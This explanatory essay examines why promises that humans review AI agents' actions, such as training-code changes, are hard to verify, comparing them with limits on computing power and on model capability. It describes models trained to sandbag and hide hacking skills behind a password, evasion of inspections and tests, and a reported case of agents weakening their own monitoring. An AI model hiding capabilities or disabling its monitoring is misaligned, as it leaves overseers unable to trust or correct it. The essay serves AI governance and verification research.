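# Why commitments to keep humans in the loop are hard to verify

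## What does a promise to keep humans in the loop commit anyone to, and what would checking it involve?

"Human in the loop" usually means that an automated system waits for a person's approval before it acts. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps, such as editing software) often ask their users for approval as they work, and that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main way of reducing risk. Competing companies or states could also promise one another to keep people in charge of certain decisions. The problem with such a promise, called an oversight commitment, is that each party needs a way to check whether the other is keeping it.

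### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before it goes ahead. A human on the loop watches while the machine acts by itself, and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody is in a position to step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets the objectives and looks at overall performance, and so learns late about harm in any single case.

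Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that being in the loop and being on it differ in kind, not just in the degree of control. Suppose a bank uses AI to grant loans. If a loan officer has to sign each one, no loan is granted without the signature, so the officer helps produce the decision. If the system grants loans by itself and a supervisor can freeze them, the system decides whether or not the supervisor acts, and the supervisor can only correct the decision.

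*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes from this that oversight in the full sense belongs on the loop rather than in it. A person who has to approve every output becomes a step in the process, and if approval is routine, that step provides no oversight. So a company could keep a promise of human approval to the letter with nominal review, in which the approver lacks the time, information or authority to refuse.

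On-the-loop arrangements are hard to verify for a different reason. If the person monitoring the system rightly never steps in, every output is the same as it would have been without them. Baum and Laux argue that this person is not idle, because they would have vetoed a bad output. That seems right, but it is a claim about what would have happened, and a rival who sees only the outputs can't tell whether the person was paying attention.

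In practice people use the terms more loosely than this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* counts as human-in-the-loop any approach in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the phrase for systems in which the AI makes most of the routine decisions and people handle the exceptions and high-risk cases. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore commits a company to very little unless someone writes down what the phrase covers. Two companies could sign the same promise, one could keep paying people to label data while the other has a person look at one decision in a hundred, and both could say in good faith that they had kept it.

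### An invented example

Suppose two fictional AI developers, Alder and Birch, each use AI agents to improve the code that trains their next models. Each company's agents propose 10,000 changes a day. Alder and Birch promise each other that a person will review every change.

The setting is plausible. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude was writing 80% of its code, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. It also makes sense to make promises about training code, because a mistake there, or a change that an agent deliberately slips in, can affect every model the code later produces.

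The promise sounds strict. It still leaves at least five things open.

One open question is which decisions the promise covers. "Every change to the code that trains new models" might or might not include the scripts that select training data, the file that sets the learning rate, or the tests that decide whether a model is good enough to keep. The promise also depends on what counts as one change. If Birch's agents bundle 10,000 small changes into 100 large ones, the number of reviews falls by 99%, though the code to be checked is the same, and Birch has not violated the wording of the agreement. Many companies would want to narrow the coverage openly, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends something like this, with a person approving decisions that are above a certain value or concern vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. That is a reasonable way to run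 a company, but in a mutual promise it raises the question of who decides which changes are important, and whether an AI agent does the sorting.

Whether a person is in the loop also depends on timing, because the review must happen before the change takes effect. Someone who reviews it afterwards is at best on the loop, and only if the change can still be reversed. Later review can come too late even for code edits, most of which engineers can undo in seconds, because a training run that has used the faulty code for a week has already produced a model.

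What the reviewer sees also matters. A reviewer may get the full text of a change, the reasons for it and the test results, or only a two-line summary that another agent wrote. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for the overseer to have, when making a decision, the system's confidence level, the factors behind its output and its limits.

Time per review is the easiest of the five to quantify. If Alder's reviewers spend 15 minutes on each change, 10,000 changes take 2,500 hours a day, and at six hours of actual reviewing per person Alder needs about 417 reviewers. It needs about 56 at two minutes per change and 14 at 30 seconds. All three satisfy the sentence that Alder signed, but 30-second reviews take about a thirtieth of the staff that 15-minute reviews do. The need for throughput pushes toward shorter reviews. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes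 in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, which decays into rubber-stamping when the volume rises.

The last thing to check is whether the reviewer can refuse a change. This takes more than a "reject" button, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of changes cleared per day has a reason not to press it. The same work therefore recommends that overriding the machine not harm the reviewer's career.

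Even a promise that fixed all five points would leave out part of what makes an overseer effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for effectiveness: causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing enough about what is going on), self-control, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. Alder can write the first two into an agreement as rights and information, but the other two depend on the overseer's state of mind at the time. The EU's AI Act has the same problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists interpreting and overriding outputs among the abilities the Act expects of overseers, but also staying alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting an answer because a machine gave it, and that alertness is hard to put in a contract.

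### Why rivals would promise this to each other

Review costs Alder money and takes time. An agent often builds one change on top of another, so if each change waits two hours for a reviewer, a chain of ten adds 20 hours of waiting. The first company to drop review saves those hours. Each company may want a person to read the changes but fear that the other has quietly stopped, which gives it a reason to stop too. A mutual promise would let both keep their reviewers without either falling behind.

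This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that nobody cheat. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that states in this position cannot reach otherwise desirable deals unless they can check on one another. Companies may have reason to reduce human review even without a rival. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that nearly all the practitioners it covers agreed that human-in-the-loop is today's default, and that they widely expected a move to human-on-the-loop. One of them, speaking about the energy industry, foresaw that companies would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the systems grew. An oversight commitment therefore requires each company to maintain human review while its own engineers have respectable reasons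 to reduce it.

### The calls to pace the frontier

Talk of mutual restraint among AI companies grew much more common in 2026. In July, employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One version of the letter has 1,171 names, and the count had passed 1,300 by August 4, according to a US congressman's statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026). Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

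In early September came a letter from state lawmakers, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, calling on the labs to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive followed with an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, among them Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Amodei proposed three steps:

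1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices and commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, and Amodei called it the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable.

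Elon Musk quickly replied "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier and promised similar access for outside evaluators, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also count Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the supporters. But President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that won't happen, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, raised the most relevant doubt here, that with so much money at stake, it is hard to imagine companies holding back when they aren't sure their competitors will.

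All of these calls concern the pace of development, which is different from human review. Amodei describes pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have done so. The follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves AI. Anthropic also adopted its own limit. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes it as a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law.

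A waiting period only restricts when a company can proceed, so Birch could wait out the full 90 days and then let its agents rewrite the training code without anyone reading it. Alder could have a person read every line and still race by hiring more reviewers and buying more chips. The two kinds of promise are related, since slow and careful review limits speed somewhat, and evaluators inside a company might be able to look into both. But keeping one doesn't guarantee keeping the other, and evidence about one is of little use in checking the other.

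### What verification is for

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. They write about states, but the definition fits companies equally well. The prover is the party trying to show that it complies, and the verifier is the party that draws its own conclusion from the available information. In a mutual promise, each party is both, so Alder is the prover for its own code and the verifier for Birch's.

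The most obvious purpose of verification is detection. If Birch stops reviewing changes, Alder wants to know soon enough to act. Verification can also deter Birch from cheating in the first place, since Birch has less to gain if it expects Alder to find out and respond. The checks needn't catch every lapse to do this, as long as the chance of discovery is high enough to make cheating unattractive. Verification also builds confidence, which matters most to parties that keep their promises. If Alder reviews every change but can't show it, the agreement may still collapse because Birch suspects Alder of cheating and drops its own reviewers. Harack and colleagues point to the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of agreements that governments thought realistic.

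Some checking needs no help from the party being checked. Harack and colleagues call such methods unilateral, and they include the satellites and spies that states use to watch each other. They consider these methods of limited use for rules about computation, because one state has no reliable way to see in detail what another is computing. The methods seem unlikely to work better for rules about human review. Alder might learn how many engineers Birch employs, perhaps from job advertisements, but not whether those engineers read what they approve. The alternative is cooperative verification, in which the prover takes an active part. This involves what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness that would demonstrate compliance may also make the prover less secure. Birch could prove a good deal by letting Alder's people read its code changes and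 the reviewers' comments on them, but the changes would also show them, day by day, how Birch builds its models.

The timing of the check also matters. Before the agents start work, a verifier can inspect whether the software blocks any change that lacks a person's approval, whether Birch has 417 reviewers or 14, and whether their contracts let them say no. This can stop a bad arrangement before it does harm, but it only establishes that Birch is able to comply. Afterwards, the verifier can go through records, pick out some changes, and ask the reviewers what they saw and why they approved them. If the records are complete and accurate, this is evidence of what Birch did, but by then the changes are already in the code and perhaps in a finished model. Alder would want the first check because a late discovery may be of no use to it, and the second because Birch could switch off the approval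 step the day after the inspectors leave.

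## Why are limits on computing power and on capabilities easier to check?

Suppose Alder and Birch replaced human review with a cruder commitment not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Birch could still cheat after the inspectors left, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, working together for months. The chips fill large buildings, draw a great deal of electricity and come from a handful of manufacturers, so Alder has equipment it can count.

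According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), chips are better for a verifier to track than electricity, data or algorithms, which AI also needs. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that a company could easily hide them.

### Counting the chips

New chips are easy to track because so few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it into a monitored data centre. If tracking failed,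 governments could stop production.

Chips that already exist are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers should find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As algorithms improve, a dangerous training run may need fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the checking to fail.

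A state could also hide a data centre, and one suggested method is to build it underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy such sites would be to detect. But few companies know how to build a data centre on the seabed, as Baker and colleagues point out, so the state would probably have to tell one of them about the secret site.

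Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Their low-tech version needs no new technology, but it does require governments to let inspectors into declared data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

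### Checking what the chips are doing

Alder can use the number of chips to work out how much Birch could compute, but not what Birch did compute. Baker and colleagues therefore say the verifier has to confirm both that the declared uses of the chips obey the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

For declared uses, Alder must check that Birch's chips ran the jobs Birch listed and that those jobs were allowed. For undeclared uses, it must check that there are no secret jobs in the data centres it knows about and no secret data centres. Birch needs to get past only one of these four checks to hide a violation, and it will pick the one where it is least likely to get caught, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

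Suppose inspectors are searching for secret jobs, and the limit on a single training run is 20 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Birch has declared 50,000 chips, which can do 1.2 million chip-hours a day, or 108 million in 90 days, and it gives the inspectors a log of every job. If they can confirm jobs that add up to 94% of the 90-day total, about 6.5 million chip-hours remain unexplained, a third of what a forbidden run would need. Birch could keep using the unexplained hours for a secret run, but at that rate it would need about nine months to reach the limit.

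In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They don't think their simpler baseline method would be robust enough to verify a slowdown.

To confirm the log, the inspectors need evidence from the chips, nearby devices or the people who work with the chips. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of such evidence. They call them layers because each could in principle be enough to confirm the log, and using several together would provide a backup if one failed.

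One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip can block all system software except an approved version, and that software can sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a particular model. This gives the most direct view of the computation, but it relies on the chip's security features, which have a mixed record at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and by the paper's estimate, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

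Another layer uses network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips so that the verifier can see whether it fits the declared job. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. The verifier also learns nothing from taps if the data is encrypted and the prover keeps the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a related idea for the traffic in and out of a whole data centre. The verifier records the time of each transmission and its hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. The prover must later show that its declared jobs match the recorded hashes. The method does not address computers the prover never declared.

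A third layer consists of analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power draw and temperature. The verifier reruns random pieces of the declared jobs on chips it trusts to see whether they give the claimed results. It then checks whether the declared jobs account for all the power the data centre used. Because the measurements have margins of error, a small secret job can go undetected.

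The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They need little new technology, so they could start soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work against a small group of loyal and closely watched employees. Secrets are harder to keep when many people work on a project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. They warn that automation could reduce the number of people who need to know about a project, which is more plausible now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

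These methods are designed for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. On-chip features and network taps might also reveal smaller uses of a frontier model, but the other methods probably wouldn't. The methods are therefore suited to checking a limit on large training runs, but they help much less with a promise that a single agent could break in an afternoon.

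### Testing what a model can do

A capability limit restricts what a model can do, regardless of the resources used to train it. Alder and Birch might agree, for example, not to keep any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without help. To check Birch's compliance, Alder has to test Birch's model and know that the model it tested is the one Birch uses.

Scher and Thiergart describe how this could work without either side revealing its secrets. Some chips have a protected area that runs only code both parties have approved. Birch loads its model, Alder loads its tests, and neither sees what the other put in. The same technique can show that the model's code and weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) are identical in the test and in normal use. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted existing versions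 of this technology with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined, but they expect that skilled attackers could break them.

A model's capabilities are easier to check than human review because the model is a file that stays the same during an inspection. Alder can run a test a thousand times, look at the model's internal workings, or train it a little further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. It can do all this without knowing how Birch's staff work.

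Still, a test can prove that Birch broke the limit more easily than it can prove that Birch kept it. If the model breaks into the test network, Birch has broken the limit, but if the model fails, Alder may have asked in the wrong way. Harack and colleagues call test results a lower bound on what a model can do, and note that users often keep discovering new abilities for months after a release. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so a verifier may be unable to establish many important properties even with full access and good security.

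The developer may also deliberately make the model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Birch could train a model to hide its hacking skills unless the prompt contained a password. Alder's testers, who don't have the password, would see an ordinary model. Further training might not bring the skills out either, because it works by strengthening signs of them, and the locked model may show no sign. Harack and colleagues consider it an open question whether even skilled people with full access to the model would detect this.

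Alder can also only test models that it knows about. Checking the products that Birch sells would miss a model that Birch uses only inside the company. Baker and colleagues also note that a dishonest company might recognise the tester's questions and answer them with something other than the model being tested. Chip records help to reveal hidden models, because training a new frontier model secretly would leave a large gap in the records. They help less with a modified copy of a known model, since small modifications take relatively little computing power.

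### How ready these methods are

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues rated how verifiable several kinds of international agreement would be, first if states adopted them immediately and then after five years of serious effort. The rating for rules on computation in data centres rose from "no" to "yes" with that effort, while the rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rose from "very limited" to "limited".

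The "yes" is stronger than it may look because it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that states can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that the rules must cover even secret military uses. But it depends on work that states would have to do first. One version of the plan needs special verification hardware in the data centres and a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected, where they can check sensitive data without reading it.

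More than a year later, the tools were still not ready for use. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. That would be very expensive, but limits on chips have the advantage that when subtler checks fail, inspectors can cut the power to a building and confirm that it stays off. The equivalent for human review would be to switch off the agents, which would leave nothing to review.

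So limits on computing power are easier to check than promises of human review, but they aren't yet easy to check.

### Why use is harder to regulate than development

A requirement for human review is a rule about how people use a model after it is developed. Harack and colleagues consider rules on use, which they call "deployment", generally harder to verify than rules on development, and they give four main reasons. They were writing about other rules, but most of their reasons apply at least as strongly to human review.

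The most important reason is context. People use models for many purposes, in many places and on many kinds of equipment, and the same computation can be permitted in one setting and forbidden in another. The report's example is a model that looks for security flaws. A company may use it to search its own systems, while a criminal may use it to search someone else's, and the model's input and output could be identical in both cases. Human review raises the same problem all the time. On Monday, one of Birch's agents proposes a change to the training code, and an engineer reads and approves it. On Tuesday, the agent makes an identical change that nobody reads. The chips did the same work on both days, so even a perfect record of their activity wouldn't show Alder on which day Birch broke its promise.

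Rules on use also require the verifier to see more private information, which worsens the tension between transparency and security. To verify human review, Alder would need to see Birch's code, not just its total chip-hours.

A third difficulty is that a small amount of use can do serious harm. A verifier of training runs can ignore small jobs, because training a frontier model takes a large one. But Harack and colleagues point out that a modest amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so a verifier would have to examine a large share of what the model does. One unreviewed change to Birch's training code could also do lasting damage while using almost no computing power.

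The fourth reason concerns the time checking takes. Inference is running a trained model to get an answer, and most ways of proving that a particular inference took place as claimed are many times slower than the inference itself. This matters less for human review, because the usual remedy, rerunning the inference on trusted chips, can't verify the review anyway. Alder could rerun Birch's agent and get exactly the same change to the code, but that wouldn't show whether the engineer who was supposed to read the change had done so.

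Harack and colleagues expect some data-centre rules on inference, as well as on training, to become verifiable, so rules on use are not hopeless. The inference rules they list cover matters such as which model runs, how much computing it may use, what subjects it may discuss and which users may ask sensitive questions. A verifier can look for most of these in the computation or in the account that requested it, but can't tell from either whether a person was paying attention.

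### Proving that nothing went unreviewed

It is easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has a certain AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence of different kinds to prove it lacks that capability. Similarly, they note that a state may be able to give a convincing account of what one team does, but will struggle to show that no other team is doing forbidden work.

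Birch's promise is of this second kind. Birch claims that a person reviewed every change, which means that no unreviewed change took place anywhere in the company. Even if Birch can show a thousand changes with real, thoughtful comments from reviewers, another group of agents could be changing another copy of the code with nobody reviewing their work.

Verifiers can make such negative claims manageable in three ways, according to Harack and colleagues. They ask the other side to declare its sites and activities, which gives them a definite list to check. They look separately for things missing from the list. And where an activity depends on something scarce, they use the total supply to work out the most that could be hidden.

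The first two can at least partly work for human review. Birch could declare which agents may change its training code, and Alder could look for others. Whistleblowers might be quite useful, because reviewers know whether they are reviewing. Baker and colleagues similarly think whistleblower programmes could check security rules well where the rules plainly affect employees' daily work.

The third method made the chip calculation possible, but it can't show that Birch kept a promise of human review. Birch had 108 million chip-hours available in 90 days, so each hour that Alder confirmed was an hour Birch couldn't have used for a secret training run. In human review, the scarce resource is the reviewers' time. If 15-minute reviews would take 417 reviewers and Alder finds only 14, it has caught Birch breaking a promise of 15-minute reviews. But if it finds all 417, it has learned only that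 Birch had enough people. A chip count is useful because it shows the most forbidden work Birch could have done, but a reviewer count shows only how much of the promised work was possible, not how much Birch did.

Random sampling is another option. For inference, Harack and colleagues suggest that the prover first commit to a record that it can't alter later, and that the verifier then randomly choose which entries to examine. Suppose Alder examines 300 of Birch's 10,000 changes each day. If Birch leaves 1% of changes unreviewed, the day's sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If Birch skips review for just one important change, the chance of sampling it is 3%. Alder would also have to recognise an unreviewed change when it saw one, and the sample couldn't include changes missing from the record.

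The differences between the three kinds of promise look like this to an inspector:

| | Limit on computing power | Limit on capability | Promise of human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trace | Chips, buildings, power use | The model is a file; training it left traces in chip use | Very little; an office looks much the same whether or not people read what they approve |
| Unit of measurement | Chips, chip-hours or number of calculations | Score on an agreed test | No single unit; share of decisions reviewed and minutes per review each capture a part |
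| Time to reverse | Months to complete a large forbidden training run | Months to train a new model, less to modify an old one, moments to unlock a hidden skill | Possibly seconds, if approval is a software setting |
| What a single inspection proves | How many chips are at the site, and so the most it can compute | That the model can do at least what it did in the test | That people were able to review decisions on the day of the visit |

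The months in the first column need a qualification, because Birch could quickly move its declared chips from a permitted job to a forbidden one without buying anything. The forbidden run would still take a long time to finish, which would give Alder a chance to notice it. By contrast, an unreviewed code change takes effect as soon as the agent makes it.

### What rules on chips and training leave unprotected

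These difficulties are a reason to put rules where verifiers can check them. Harack and colleagues favour "upstream" rules, which cover chips, chip factories and the training of models, over rules on how people later use the models. They argue that states can keep such agreements stable more easily. They also draw on political theory that favours bargaining over the sources of power, such as coal and steel, rather than over finished weapons such as tanks. Finally, nobody knows how powerful AI will become or what people will use it for, so a rule about how AI systems are made is likely to stay useful in more possible futures than a rule about one particular use.

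Upstream rules would also make human control somewhat easier to verify. To monitor how a company uses a model, a verifier has to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a data centre well enough to stop the model's weights from leaving, and monitoring it closely. If Birch's models could run only in three known buildings, Alder would have far fewer places to search for unreviewed agents.

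Lifland (2026) goes further in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, arguing that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research needs audited reports of how companies use their computing power. This includes restrictions that don't mention computing, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally. Without the reports, the company can do the forbidden thing on chips that nobody is monitoring. The argument seems right for human review too, because Alder can't trust a record of reviewed changes if Birch may have a second set of agents on undeclared chips.

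Such reports are still not enough to verify that a human was in the loop. Dean and Larsen's proposed sample records include the type of job, the user, the chips, the chip-hours and the model. The entry for an agent that rewrote some training code could be the same whether or not anyone read the result.

Harack and colleagues accept that upstream rules about how companies create models can't enforce a requirement that a model behave differently in different contexts, except perhaps with much better-understood models in the future. Companies might instead train the agents themselves to keep the promise. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that a few years of research could probably make the AI systems of the time refuse to violate international agreements, though this might be extremely difficult for later systems. Birch's agents, if trained this way, could refuse to change the training code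 without a person's approval, but they couldn't easily tell whether an approval came from an engineer who read the change or from a script that approves everything.

There is a precedent for leaving out the part of an agreement that is hardest to check. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. If Alder and Birch made the same kind of compromise, they might limit chips and test each other's models but drop the clause on human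 review, so Birch could comply without employing any reviewers.

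## What follows from autonomy being a software setting?

How much an AI agent does on its own depends on what its model can do and on what people let it do without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, treats this permission as a design decision, so a very capable agent can still run under tight control. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise rates ability and permitted autonomy on separate scales. The distinction matters to Alder because giving an existing model more freedom can take one keystroke and no new training run.

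### How the setting works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its "permission mode" determines which actions need the user's approval. Anthropic says that in Manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user.

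Users can switch modes in the middle of a task by pressing Shift+Tab, or set the mode for all new sessions with one line in a settings file. Some approval prompts include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode at the same time.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works similarly. It normally runs inside a sandbox, which sets technical limits on the files and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a separate approval policy for when it must stop and ask. One more line in the settings sends those requests to another AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only the reviewer, and the main agent keeps the same sandbox.

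| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex | Where the person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each action | Manual mode | "Untrusted": asks before any command outside a trusted set | In the loop |
| Approval for classes of action | "Accept edits", or a rule such as "always allow Python commands" | "On-request": asks only to go beyond the sandbox | In the loop for whatever the rules don't cover |
| Approval by another model | Auto mode | Auto-review | On the loop, if anyone is watching |
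| Almost no approval | "Bypass permissions" | "Never", with full access | On the loop if anyone is watching, otherwise out of it |

The same model can run on the same chips in all four rows. A reviewing model uses a little extra computing power, but counting Birch's chips or testing its model wouldn't tell Alder which row Birch was in.

A company can restrict its own staff. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says that developers can share settings across an organisation and still customise their own, but administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone. This would stop a hurried engineer at Birch from loosening the rules, but it wouldn't reassure Alder about Birch's management, which controls the administrators.

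*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy an agent may run at, given its model, tools and where it operates. Alder could use such a certificate to learn how much autonomy Birch's agents were allowed, but not which setting they used last Tuesday.

### How review can erode without a decision to defect

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how much freedom people give agents. The researchers analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and the public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. They could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish but could see only single actions in the API. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the interactions.

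Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each step (being in the loop) to watching and stepping in (being on the loop). This is plausible, though Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

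The trend inside Anthropic was similar. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Among all users, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. They didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that greater ability was only part of the cause and that people were also giving the agent more autonomy.

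On the API, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex tasks, which are the hardest to check. The true levels are probably lower, because Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none. The figures also come from one company and mostly concern software.

Later figures support this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

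The default also changed in August 2026. Until then, new Claude Code users had to choose to give up manual approval. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14, new sessions on most of its subscription plans would start in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Auto mode was already the default for the company's own staff.

Anthropic had reasons for this that were unrelated to competition. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in March in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), although the two figures may not be measured in the same way. A quarter of sessions started with permissions bypassed. In a study the company commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode stopped 89% of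 the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the product being tested, but even a much smaller gap would give an honest company a safety reason to take the person out of the loop.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under manual approval, the other 720 would have interrupted a person. With Auto-review, another agent approved 713 of them and rejected seven, and only three led to a question for the user. By then, most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed, ran with Auto-review.

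Suppose Birch had signed its promise in July and counted each click on a permission prompt as a review. In mid-August, new sessions would have started in auto mode for engineers who had never chosen a mode. They would have seen a notice, but nobody at Birch would have decided to break the promise.

Individual engineers can cause the same kind of drift. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer can write in Python. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its approvals switched off. Agents can also cause drift. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. A setting may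 therefore change without management knowing.

A person can review an agent's finished work instead of answering permission prompts along the way, and for training code this may be better. Anthropic says that teams at Adobe and the robotics company Nuro let agents work in auto mode and then have engineers review the finished set of changes. Birch could do this and keep its promise, as long as the review came before the changes took effect. But the rule that a person must approve the changes is usually also a software setting that an administrator can edit.

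### What this means for an inspector

Birch already has the agents, chips and engineers it needs to stop human review, so it doesn't have to build or buy anything before it defects, though it might have to for a secret training run. The same problem arises with weapons that can switch between human and automatic firing.

An inspection therefore covers only the time when it takes place. If inspectors spend one day a month at Birch, about 290,000 changes go through on the 29 days when they are away.

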